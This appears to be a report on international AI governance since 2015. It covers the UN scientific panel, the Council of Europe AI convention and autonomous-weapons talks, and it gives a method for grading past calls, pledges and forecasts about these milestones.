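# Scoring past expectations for international AI governance since 2015

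## What was expected since 2015 and what exists in 2026

International AI governance is the body of agreements, organisations and regular meetings through which governments try to manage artificial intelligence together. Most of it is recent. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reviews the documents of the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large rich democracies, and finds that the term "artificial intelligence" appears in a 1982 address by the French president François Mitterrand and then hardly at all until 2016.

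Since about 2015, scientists, officials, company leaders and forecasters have publicly said what they thought governments would or should do about AI. Their expectations included a scientific panel like the one on climate change, an agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants, binding treaties, regular summits, and talks between the United States and China. Milestones are the useful unit for comparing these expectations with events. A milestone is a public, datable step, such as a treaty opening for signature or a body holding its first meeting.

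### Why the record starts in 2015

On 28 July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, the AI professors Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which the non-profit Future of Life Institute helped to organise. The letter concerned weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. Its signatories thought such weapons would be feasible within years, not decades. They argued that once one major power pushed ahead, the rest could mass-produce the weapons too, because no rare or costly raw materials were needed. They called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" and cited as precedents the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, nuclear weapons in space and blinding lasers.

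The letter drew attention well beyond those who follow arms control. *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) reported over 1,700 researchers and 11,000 other signatories at the launch, and Communications of the ACM (2015) named Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking among them. By mid-January 2016, 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 others had signed, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. The coalition also noted press coverage, including in the Guardian and the New York Times.

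The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty against weapons that cause excessive injury, had already agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and Walsh said at the time that the letter was meant to help those talks along. The idea of an international AI treaty came before a wide public in 2015, but there is a case for starting in 2013. That would lengthen the wait for a weapons treaty by two years and change little else, since the other prominent proposals all came later. The letter's signatories named no forum or deadline and did not say when they expected governments to act.

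### Two models: the IPCC and the IAEA

Most proposals for a new AI institution borrow from one of two existing ones.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research and does none of its own. Every few years it brings together several hundred scientists, who write down what the literature supports and how confident they are. Other experts and governments review the drafts, and delegates from the member governments then approve the short summary line by line. The IPCC has no authority beyond this, so a government that approves a summary can still license a new coal mine. Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up the IPCC in 1988 without needing any parliament to ratify it, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it that December.

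The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, helps states use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and checks that they do not divert material into weapons. It carries out these checks under safeguards agreements with individual states. Each state reports how much nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors visit, compare the reports with what they find, take samples, and install seals and cameras. If the figures do not match, the agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council.

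The International Atomic Energy Agency's authority rests on treaties. States had to ratify its founding Statute, which took effect in 1957, and its inspections reach widely because of another treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. That treaty requires member states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five nuclear powers it recognises accept inspection only at facilities they have offered.

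An assessing body therefore requires much less of a government than an inspecting one. Members contribute some staff time and a modest sum. Membership still constrains them a little, since governments haggle for days over IPCC summaries, presumably because it is awkward to disown a sentence their own delegates have approved. An inspecting body can't start work until there is a rule for its inspectors to check against. Its members must disclose things they would rather keep to themselves, let foreign officials onto their sites, and face the consequences of a bad finding. With AI, those sites would probably be data centres, and many of the secrets would belong to private companies. A state can accept an assessing body and refuse an inspecting one, so progress towards an assessment panel is weak evidence of progress towards an inspection agency.

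### Declarations, resolutions and treaties

Four organisations produce most of the relevant texts. The UN General Assembly gives each of the UN's 193 member states one vote. The Council of Europe, in Strasbourg, has 46 member states and oversees the European Convention on Human Rights. It is separate from the European Union (EU) and includes non-EU countries such as Britain, Switzerland and Turkey. The G7 consists of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, whose leaders meet every year and issue joint statements. The OECD, in Paris, has 38 mostly rich member countries, and it collects policy data and drafts common standards.

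The least binding thing such a body can produce is a declaration, a political statement that states, and sometimes companies, sign. Nobody ratifies it and no court enforces it. Examples include the AI principles that the OECD adopted in 2019 and the code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 issued in 2023. Declarations can lapse without anyone breaking a rule. As Kraus recounts, leading AI companies signed an accord at the 2024 Munich Security Conference to curb AI's risks to elections. It expired at the end of that year, and nobody at the 2025 conference tried to replace it. Governments still take declarations seriously enough to refuse to sign some of them, as the United States and Britain did at the Paris AI summit in 2025.

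A General Assembly resolution has more standing, but it is still only a recommendation to states, whereas the Security Council can bind them. Kraus notes that all 193 members, including China, supported the Assembly's first major resolution on AI, which the Biden administration initiated. Support was probably that broad in part because the text obliged no state to do anything. The Assembly has more power within the UN itself, where it can create bodies and give them work. In August 2025 it adopted resolution 79/325, which set up a scientific panel on AI and a recurring meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to Fudan University (2026), the panel turns scattered research into a factual baseline, and states, companies and civil society discuss policy at the Dialogue.

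The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI. Like any treaty, it is binding under international law only on the states that consent to it. The OECD has documented more than 1,300 national and international AI policies, and GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study of the convention, observes that the vast majority are non-binding.

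### From signature to entry into force

A treaty takes effect in stages, often years apart. Negotiators agree on a text and open it for signature. A state that signs supports the text and accepts a limited duty not to undermine the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. To ratify, the government deposits a formal document agreeing to be bound, usually after a vote in parliament. Most treaties enter into force, and begin to bind the states that ratified them, only after a set number of ratifications.

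The Framework Convention shows how much time can pass between the stages. Negotiations began in 2022, and the text opened for signature on 5 September 2024. According to the Council of Europe, five signatories must ratify the treaty, including at least three Council of Europe member states. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. The Council of Europe (2026) dates that ratification to 15 May 2026, about twenty months after the first signatures.

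The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five the treaty needs but not towards the three that must come from member states. Four more ratifications are needed. If all four had come in on 5 December 2026, the treaty would have entered into force on 1 April 2027. The EU ratified for the territory of all 27 of its countries, within the limits of its powers, and none of the 27 has signed separately. Unless one does, the three member-state ratifications have to come from the 15 other Council of Europe members on the list, which include Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

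A signature is also a weak predictor of ratification. The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden, after seeking exemptions for private companies. The Trump administration complained in its 2025 AI Action Plan that too many international efforts had "advocated for burdensome regulations", so early American ratification looks unlikely.

The parties to this treaty also do not all take on the same duties. Each can either apply the convention's principles to private companies or deal with companies by other means. Norway and the EU have declared that they will apply the principles, the EU through its own AI Act. Ukraine has chosen other measures. GPPi expects this choice and an exemption for national security to weaken the treaty's effect, but it also says the compromises make it easier for more countries to join.

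### The milestones in December 2026

| Expected milestone | First prominently sought | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty banning autonomous weapons | 2015 | No treaty; states agreed in November 2026 to develop rules within two years |
| Scientific panel on AI, on the model of the IPCC | 2018 | UN panel of 40 members at work; preliminary report presented in July 2026 |
| Binding treaty on AI and human rights | 2022 | Open for signature since 2024; one ratification; not in force |
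| Inspecting agency for AI, on the model of the IAEA | 2023 | Does not exist |
| Regular AI summits | 2023 | Series running; next in Geneva in June 2027 |
| Government talks between the United States and China | 2023 | Talks held under Biden and again under Trump; no treaty |
| UN forum on AI open to all governments | 2024 | First session held in July 2026; next in New York in May 2027 |

The years in the middle column are partly a matter of judgement. Each is roughly when a proposal first had a prominent sponsor, though scholars had often suggested it earlier. Emmanuel Macron and Justin Trudeau, then the leaders of France and Canada, took up the idea of a panel like the UN's climate panel in 2018. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most powerful systems, Britain convened the first AI summit, and Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that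 their officials should talk about AI. The Council of Europe began its negotiations in 2022, and UN member states promised the forum in 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy.

The UN panel has a similar purpose to the IPCC, but governments run the IPCC and approve its summaries. The UN panel's members serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution, according to the United Nations. The panel presented its preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where participants discussed its findings in four thematic groups, according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

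Geneva hosts meetings from two separate series that are easily confused. The Global Dialogue is a UN event with a UN secretariat, and the United Nations (2026) has scheduled its next session for New York. The AI summits began outside the UN, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and a different country hosts each one. Switzerland will host the summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that the Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced those dates at the Global Dialogue, before several thousand people from more than 170 countries.

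Early contacts between Washington and Beijing had some substance. Kraus credits Biden and Xi with agreeing to limit AI's part in nuclear decisions and bringing senior officials together in Geneva to discuss the technology. Neither step produced a text that binds either country.

After a week of talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November 2026, the meeting's chair said that the 128 states taking part would start drafting an international "instrument" over the next two years, as The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reported. An instrument can be a treaty or something much softer, so the agreement leaves open whether the eventual rules will be binding. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reported that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel were among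 those opposed, and the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

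## How to turn a call, a pledge or a forecast into something that can be scored

To score old statements fairly, a grader needs rules that settle disputes the same way in every case. For example, supporters of the 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons could call the November 2026 agreement to draft an "instrument" half a success, while critics could answer that there is still no ban and that the signatories never predicted one. The grader first collects the statements from a fixed list and sorts them into calls, pledges and forecasts. The grader then writes criteria from the speaker's own words, grades the outcome under a strict and a lenient reading, and records whatever is still open.

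We can apply all five to an invented example. Suppose a professor told a conference on 1 January 2021 that "a world AI body will be founded within five years", and a grader scores the statement on 5 December 2026.

### Collecting statements from a fixed list

People tend to remember proposals that were big successes or notorious failures, so a list drawn up from memory will include too few of the proposals that nobody took up.

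In *Futurist predictions*, Luu graded old predictions by well-known futurists, taking the names from Wikipedia's list of futurists. All of them had poor records. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7%, Patrick Dixon 10% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. For contrast, Luu added a few good forecasters from memory, among them Steve Yegge, who scored 50%, and Bryan Caplan, who scored 100%. Luu warned that this introduces bias, because these people came to mind for their decent records.

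Maas and Villalobos (2023) have already compiled a suitable list of proposals for international AI institutions. Their review, the Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, covers 49 proposals for new bodies, grouped by what each body would do. It also covers 35 existing or past examples that proposers often cite as models, and 24 that proposers rarely cite. The announcement of an earlier version put the number of proposals at 47, so a grader should note which version the sample comes from.

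| Type of institution | Main task | One proposed body |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Give governments a shared picture of the evidence | Global AI Observatory |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Help states agree on a response | International AI Organisation, as a forum |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Bring national rules into line | International AI Organization, to certify jurisdictions |
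| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Stop dangerous development or spread | International AI Safety Agency, to approve large training runs |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Contain shocks and give early warning | Geotechnology Stability Board |
| International joint research | Pool scientists and computing power | "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Share the technology with those who lack it | Frontier AI Collaborative |

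Statisticians call such a list a sampling frame, because it fixes in advance which cases can enter the sample. This one is especially useful because Maas and Villalobos compiled it in 2023, before most of the proposals had had time to succeed or fail, so the outcomes could hardly have influenced what they included. A grader can take every entry or draw some at random, but should not hand-pick them.

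The frame also has large gaps. Maas and Villalobos looked only at new institutions, so they left out plans to adapt existing bodies and treaties that create no organisation, such as a ban on autonomous weapons. Their list also stops in 2023, though *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) still refers readers to it for proposals for new institutions. For later proposals, a grader could start with the Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*, an online catalogue that builds partly on the 2023 review. Nearly everything in the frame is a call, so pledges have to come from official texts such as summit communiqués, and forecasts from the question lists of forecasting platforms. The professor's sentence can be included only if it appears in one of the chosen sources.

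### Sorting calls, pledges and forecasts

The professor's statement is a forecast because the professor said that something will happen and had no power to bring it about. It would be a call if the professor had said that governments *should* found a world AI body, and a pledge if a group of heads of government had said "we will found one".

Calls, pledges and forecasts need separate scores because they fail for different reasons, and a combined success rate would have no clear meaning. A failed forecast means that the speaker misjudged what would happen. A failed pledge means that governments did not do what they promised, and some may never have meant to. An unanswered call shows only that the speaker did not persuade enough people.

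A statement's verb often shows whether it is a commitment. Researchers at the University of Toronto have graded the promises of G7 summits every year since 1996, and the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) sets out their rules. Words such as "pledge", "agree" and "will" normally mark a commitment, while "urge", "welcome" and "call on" normally don't. "Should" is harder to classify. The Toronto researchers usually count it in summit texts if the leaders are talking about themselves or an organisation they control. A G7 statement that NATO should do something counts as a commitment because G7 members dominate NATO, but the same statement from the BRICS, a group of emerging powers that includes no NATO members, counts only as advice. The classification varies for statements about what the UN should do, which complicates scoring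 for AI because the UN created both the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.

In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016) studied 18,743 election pledges in 12 countries. They accepted soft wording such as "we support", provided the promised action or result could be tested. They excluded a promise to "ensure that our government shows respect for families" because it could not be tested, despite its firm wording. Testability is probably a better requirement than firm wording for AI governance too, since nobody can check whether leaders have kept a promise that they "will ensure" trustworthy AI.

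A forecast with a stated probability can receive a Brier score, the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, while other forecasts can only receive a grade. For example, the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) forecasts that the world "will likely see" several overlapping institutions rather than a single one, but it gives no numerical probability or date.

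### Writing criteria from the speaker's own words

Resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide whether an expected event counts as having happened. For an institution or a treaty, four points cover most of what people disagree about:

- Did it come to exist?
- By when?
- With what powers?
- With which members?

The grader fills in each point from what the speaker said and leaves the others blank. Many points will be blank, since Maas and Villalobos concluded that most of the proposals they reviewed were vague and did not work out the specific features an institution would need. A grader who fills the gaps with what a sensible person must have meant is scoring their own invention.

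Writing precise criteria takes a lot of work even when the people behind the ideas can be consulted. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 people, most of them AI experts, about events that would change their minds on the risk from AI. They then wrote 75 questions that an outsider could settle. For one question, about AI systems taking practical control of people's lives, they listed several thresholds, any one of which would make the answer yes. One is that AI systems in some country prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election by 2030. Someone grading an old proposal usually has only the text and cannot ask its author whether a threshold such as 5% is about right.

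Dates are easier, as long as the grader respects how precise the speaker was. The volunteers who graded predictions for *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* had a written rule for this. A prediction of a major pandemic "in 2018" would be false or weakly false, since COVID-19 came later, but "around 2018" would be true or weakly true. Graders can sometimes get a deadline from a vague phrase. The Global Governance Program treats "medium term" in G20 texts as up to about five years, so it applied a tougher standard after 2014 to the G20 leaders' 2009 promise to phase out fossil fuel subsidies over the medium term. If the speaker gave no hint of a date, the grader leaves that point blank.

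Two more rules prevent easy successes. Nothing that already existed when the statement was made can count as the expected event, and each statement gets one verdict, however many clauses it has. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided passages from a 1999 book by Kurzweil into 172 statements for volunteers to grade. One was that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and the next was that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer commented on *Assessing Kurzweil* that the graders had to mark the first false and the second true, so a wrong prediction about roads produced one success out of two.

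For the professor's sentence to count as fulfilled, an international body for AI must exist by 1 January 2026, and its membership must make it a "world" body. The professor did not mention any powers.

### Grading under a strict and a lenient reading

The grader marks each point as met, partly met or not met, and goes through the points twice because the grade depends heavily on how much one demands of a word like "body". The strict reading requires everything the speaker specified, including the date, the powers and the members. The lenient reading requires only a recognisable version, even if it arrived late or was weaker or smaller than specified. To count as recognisable, that version should at least do the main job the speaker had in mind.

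The obvious candidate for the professor's world AI body is the UN's scientific panel.

| Point | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| Did it come to exist? | Not met: a world body is an organisation that states join, and the panel is a group of experts | Met: the panel is an official international body for AI |
| By when? | Not met: no such organisation existed on 1 January 2026 | Met: the General Assembly set up the panel in August 2025 |
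| With what powers? | Blank | Blank |
| With which members? | Partly met: all 193 UN members had a vote on creating it, but its 40 members are individuals | Met: the panel serves the whole UN |

The professor was wrong under the strict reading and right under the lenient one. The graders agree on the facts but disagree about one noun, and the professor did not say enough to settle it. If the sentence had been about "an agency with inspectors", both readings would have given the same answer, since a panel that writes reports does not do an inspector's job. Both verdicts are worth publishing for every statement, and a pattern is worth trusting only if it appears in both, because one that appears under a single reading may be a product of that reading.

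Combining grades into one number hides how the score was reached. The Global Governance Program gives a government +1 for full compliance, 0 for work in progress and −1 for failure, and often converts the average into a percentage, so a summit with every commitment still in progress would score 50%. In 2026 it also tried adjusting for ambition by halving the scores of modest commitments. For the 2025 G7 summit, it reports 78% compliance with twelve ambitious commitments and only 35% with eight modest ones, and finds the gap paradoxical. But average compliance with all twenty was 75%, so the modest ones must have averaged about 70% before the halving, which accounts for most of the gap.

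### Recording what is still undecided

If the professor had spoken on 1 January 2023 instead, the five years would run until the start of 2028. The lenient verdict would already be "met", but the strict verdict would be "undecided" because states would still have a year to found an organisation.

A grader can record a success as soon as it happens but has to wait for the deadline to record a failure, so counting the settled cases before every deadline has passed biases the results toward success. The main tally should include only statements whose deadline has passed, with the others in a separate list. Statements without a deadline also belong in that list, and some will stay there permanently. For example, the Carnegie Endowment's forecast of overlapping institutions has arguably come true, but without a deadline it could never be scored as a failure.

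The Global Governance Program scores a promise −1 if the deadline has passed and its researchers have exhausted their sources without finding evidence. That is reasonable for G7 promises, since governments like to advertise what they have done. It would be too harsh for confidential talks between the United States and China, where officials may have agreed on something and kept quiet about it, so "unknown" is the better entry. In Armstrong's exercise, the volunteers could not judge slightly more than 10% of Kurzweil's predictions, and a record of AI diplomacy with no undecidable cases would look suspicious.

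When a process is still under way, the most useful entry is its exact status on the day of scoring. A later grader of the Council of Europe's convention would know where to resume from "open for signature, one ratification, not in force on 5 December 2026", but not from "partly met".

### When a call reveals what its author expected

The main objection to scoring calls is that they are not predictions. Someone who calls for a world AI agency and doesn't get one has not been wrong about anything. People often campaign for things because they expect governments to do nothing otherwise.

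An unanswered call does not prove that its author expected too much, though it is often treated as proof. Some authors state their doubts explicitly. Daniel Dewey discussed a single international project with a monopoly on hazardous AI development and, as Maas and Villalobos note, admitted that the idea might be politically intractable. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) described four possible institutions and left open whether they were viable. The 2015 weapons letter named neither a forum nor a deadline. A grader can learn from such calls what people wanted and whether they got it, but not what they thought would happen.

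Calls that include a date, a budget or a draft mandate are better evidence of expectations, because few people will work out such details for something they consider hopeless. Luke Kemp and others proposed an intergovernmental panel on AI that would produce a full assessment every three years and quick special reports in between, which suggests that they could picture governments running it. Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith wanted an international AI organisation to begin with "a relatively low level of institutional formality" and with non-binding instruments, presumably because they were thinking about what states would accept.

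Even these details can be opening bids, so they need some caution. Thomson and colleagues point out that political parties have good reasons to make pledges they may be unable to keep, since these leave room for negotiation and show loyalty to key supporters. Republican platforms in the United States regularly promised a constitutional amendment banning abortion, although the party was unlikely to win the majorities it would have needed. Campaigners have at least as much reason to ask for more than they expect, and they will not have to deliver it. An ambitious date in a call is therefore best read as an upper limit on what its author thought attainable. A concession is better evidence, since campaigners have little reason to lower their demands before anyone has objected. A grader can score both as implied expectations, provided they are kept separate from real forecasts.

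### Hindsight in criteria written after the event

Hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome more predictable once one knows it, can distort resolution criteria as well as opinions. Anyone who writes criteria in December 2026 for a statement from 2021 knows that the UN has a 40-member panel. Without noticing, they may define "body" to include the panel if they admire the UN, or to exclude it if they are sceptical.

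Kurzweil's record shows how much a score can depend on the grader. Kurzweil himself counted 127 of his 147 predictions as correct, or 86%. Armstrong's nine volunteers rated predictions "true" or "weakly true" in 42% of their assessments, and a second group of volunteers did so in 30%. Luu found 7% correct after checking a Wikipedia list that a supporter had cited as evidence for the 86%. The lists and scales differ, so differences between graders do not explain the whole spread, but the two volunteer groups judged the same book.

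Hindsight also affects how hard a prediction looks. In the comments on *Assessing Kurzweil*, one volunteer found it obvious that China would become a powerful economic player, then wondered whether this was hindsight. Another reader replied that China could have stalled as Japan did. This exchange is an anecdote and does not show how large the bias is.

A second grader helps, especially one who has not seen the first grader's verdict. Thomson and colleagues had seven researchers grade 40 election pledges as fully, partially or not fulfilled. A country specialist supplied the evidence but withheld their own conclusion, and on average two researchers agreed 93% of the time. Agreement was lower on what counted as a pledge. When nine researchers marked up part of a Canadian party manifesto, average agreement between pairs was 74%. The team calculated the two figures differently, and the 93% is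 somewhat inflated because everyone worked from the same evidence. Still, a second grader seems most useful for deciding what counts as a pledge. A second grader can't fully correct for hindsight, because both graders know how things turned out and can agree on criteria that are clear but unfair.

A rule written in advance deals with the bias more directly. Forecasting platforms fix their criteria when they open a question. Graders of older statements can't do this, but they can borrow a rule written for a different case. The Global Governance Program maintains general guidelines for this purpose and adds to them whenever a new problem comes up. A grader who decides that a "world body" must be one that states can join has to apply that definition to every statement in the sample, even when the result is unwelcome.

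A reader of *Kurzweil's predictions*, an article on the same forecasts, suggested a further check, which is to show some graders the opposite statement. One group would grade "a world AI body will be founded within five years", and another "no world AI body will be founded within five years". Suppose 60% of the first group and 55% of the second mark their statement true. The two figures should total no more than about 100%, so the extra 15 points come from graders being generous to whichever statement they are shown. A word as loose as "body" could easily make the surplus larger.

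## Calls for an IPCC for AI and the UN scientific panel

Governments have twice tried to create a scientific panel on AI like the IPCC. Canada and France announced the first in 2018, but by the time it started work in 2020 it had become a partnership for applied projects. The UN General Assembly created the second in August 2025, and its members published a first report in July 2026. Neither body closely resembles the IPCC, so the grades depend a good deal on whether a speaker promised a body like the IPCC or just a scientific panel.

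### The panel that Canada and France announced

On 7 June 2018, shortly before a G7 summit in Canada, Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron announced that they wanted to create an International Panel on AI that would become a global point of reference for research results and good practice. The Canadian and French governments presented its mandate that December at a G7 conference in Montreal. Under the text Trudeau published, the panel would "support and guide the responsible adoption" of AI and write reports and assessments at its members' request. It would also set up working groups, follow what the G7, the G20, the OECD and the UN were doing about AI, and look for gaps.

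The panel's promoters presented it as an "IPCC of AI", and WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* also named the IPCC as the model. The mandate was looser than the comparison suggests, since it set no reporting cycle and did not say who would approve reports. The panel's tasks also included helping to spread AI as well as studying it, and the IPCC has no comparable task.

In May 2019, the sponsors committed to a launch date. In the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019), ministers from both countries announced that the panel "will be formally launched later this year at the Biarritz Summit", the G7 meeting that August. The panel would have a steering committee, a secretariat, working groups and a yearly conference of experts. Germany, Italy, India, Japan, Britain, New Zealand and the EU had expressed interest by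 then, but the United States was not on the list.

The Biarritz summit ended without a launch. By early 2020 the panel had a new name, the Global Partnership on AI, and WIRED reported that every G7 country except the United States supported it. In May 2020 the G7's science and technology ministers agreed to go ahead, and in June fifteen founding members, including the United States, launched the partnership. *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, the launch statement as published by the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore, describes a body that would bridge "theory and practice" by supporting research and applied projects. Its experts worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. They also had a short-term assignment on COVID-19.

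By focusing on projects, the sponsors had moved away from the IPCC in substance as well as in name. The OECD hosted the partnership's secretariat in Paris from the start and had absorbed the whole body by August 2024, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024). By then the partnership had 28 member countries plus the EU.

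### Grading the 2019 pledge and a sceptic's forecast

The May 2019 announcement was a pledge, and it fails the strict reading on its date alone, because the launch came nearly ten months after Biarritz. It does well on the other points. The partnership had a secretariat, working groups and an annual meeting of experts. All seven interested parties joined, as did six more countries. The lenient verdict is therefore "met", especially as the mission in the 2020 launch statement repeats the 2019 announcement almost word for word.

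The slogan "an IPCC of AI" should be scored separately. It fails under both readings because the partnership mostly ran projects instead of assessing published research. The sponsors used the comparison for promotion, but what they promised was more modest, and they delivered it late.

In December 2018 Eline Chivot of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, predicted in *French Proposal for an “IPCC of AI”* that the plan would only set back global cooperation on AI. Chivot argued that the IPCC's method suits climate science because there is an objective truth to find, but that no panel could settle ethical questions in the same way, or decide how much economic disruption a country should accept in return for technological progress. Chivot added that several bodies already worked on these issues, including a UN centre on AI and robotics and an EU expert group, and that G7 governments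 would achieve more by funding research and getting their laboratories to work together.

The forecast gives no date for "set back" and no way to measure it. A strict grader would mark it "unknown", because nobody can observe how much governments would have cooperated if the panel had never been proposed. A lenient grader would mark it wrong, because cooperation did not visibly decline after December 2018. The OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019, and the partnership started with 15 members in 2020 and had nearly doubled its membership by 2024.

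Chivot's forecast can't be scored as right or wrong, because it concerned an IPCC of AI and the sponsors never built one. They instead supported applied research and put experts from different countries in touch, which is fairly close to what Chivot had recommended.

### The International AI Safety Report

Interest in a panel revived after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In October 2023 a group including the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Mustafa Suleyman called for an International Panel on AI Safety, again citing the IPCC. They wanted independent experts to tell governments what AI systems could do and what risks they posed.

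Within weeks, governments at the Bletchley Park summit commissioned something similar. Britain, with the support of 28 countries and the EU, asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead a report on the state of the science on risks from advanced AI. An interim version of the report, now known as the International AI Safety Report, came out in May 2024, and the finished version followed in January 2025.

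Bengio's writers summarised existing research, as IPCC authors do, but governments had much less control over the result. According to the UK government (2024), an advisory panel with members from 30 countries, the EU and the UN oversaw the work. Its members could comment on drafts and record their disagreement, and Ireland's representative recorded an objection that the tone was "excessively negative". Bengio, as chair, made the final decision on the text. The disclaimer in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) gives the chair "ultimate responsibility" and states that the report does not represent the views of the governments that supported it.

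Pouget and colleagues considered the interim report the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of these risks, but also listed its limits. It covered only the risks of general-purpose AI. Most of the few dozen countries involved were rich, Britain had written the procedures alone, and the first mandate ran for one year.

The safety report answers the 2023 call on a lenient reading, because independent experts assessed the research on AI safety for governments and had an interim version ready about seven months after the call. On a strict reading it falls short, because a report that one government organises on a one-year mandate is not yet an international panel. A grader who accepts the report can say that a rough equivalent of the IPCC's work existed for AI by May 2024, while one who insists on a UN body would date the milestone to 2026.

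### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

Meanwhile, the UN was working on its own plan. In October 2023 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, set up a High-Level Advisory Body on AI, partly because so many countries had no part in existing efforts. Fudan University cites a UN count of 118 countries that had not joined any influential international process on AI governance. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, the advisory body recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, but not an international agency at that stage. The member states accepted both recommendations in the Global Digital Compact on 22 September.

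The Compact left most of the design to later talks, which Spain and Costa Rica led. A first draft appeared on 19 March 2025, and the UN General Assembly had a fourth revision by 17 July. According to its records, the Assembly adopted the final text, resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025.

Tony Oweke, who had negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described the disputes over the panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have loose oversight of the panel and a bigger role in nominating its members. Richer countries opposed anything that might let governments influence it. Both sides wanted to keep large technology companies at a distance, although four of the eventual 40 members work mainly at such companies in the United States. Governments were also wary of UN agencies,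 which compete for mandates and donor money, and wanted to limit them to administrative help.

Oweke says the negotiators could not agree on detailed working rules and settled for a vague text. Oweke was on one side of these talks, but the resolution supports the account on this point. Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), has no rules on how the panel should draft a report, have it reviewed or deal with disagreement among its members.

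The resolution is much more precise about the panel's membership and output. The 40 members serve for three years. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff cannot serve. Each year the panel must write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report and present it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It may also write thematic briefs. Military AI is outside its remit.

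Some outside experts had hoped the panel would publish more often. In May 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that each working group publish a report on its own subject and update it six months later, with special reports on urgent topics. The Assembly required only the annual summary and let the panel decide whether to have working groups. Money may have been a factor, since the resolution provides support "within existing resources" and invites voluntary contributions. According to Fudan University, the donors to the first report were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, a foundation.

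### The vote on the members

Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the 40 places, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). Guterres announced a list on 4 February 2026. The Assembly appointed everyone on it eight days later, this time by a recorded vote, which the United States had requested. The vote was 117 in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 members of the Assembly did not vote.

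The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Few others opposed the panel itself. Ukraine supported it but abstained over one member, a Russian nominee who, the Ukrainian delegate said, helps run a state-owned bank. Newsday reported that America's European allies voted in favour.

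American resistance had mattered more in 2019. The partnership that Canada and France wanted needed governments to join it, and the G7 reached agreement only after the United States dropped its opposition. The General Assembly can appoint a panel by majority vote, so the United States could record its objection but could not delay the appointments. This is an advantage of creating such a body through the UN, but it leaves the country with the most advanced AI companies without any commitment to the result.

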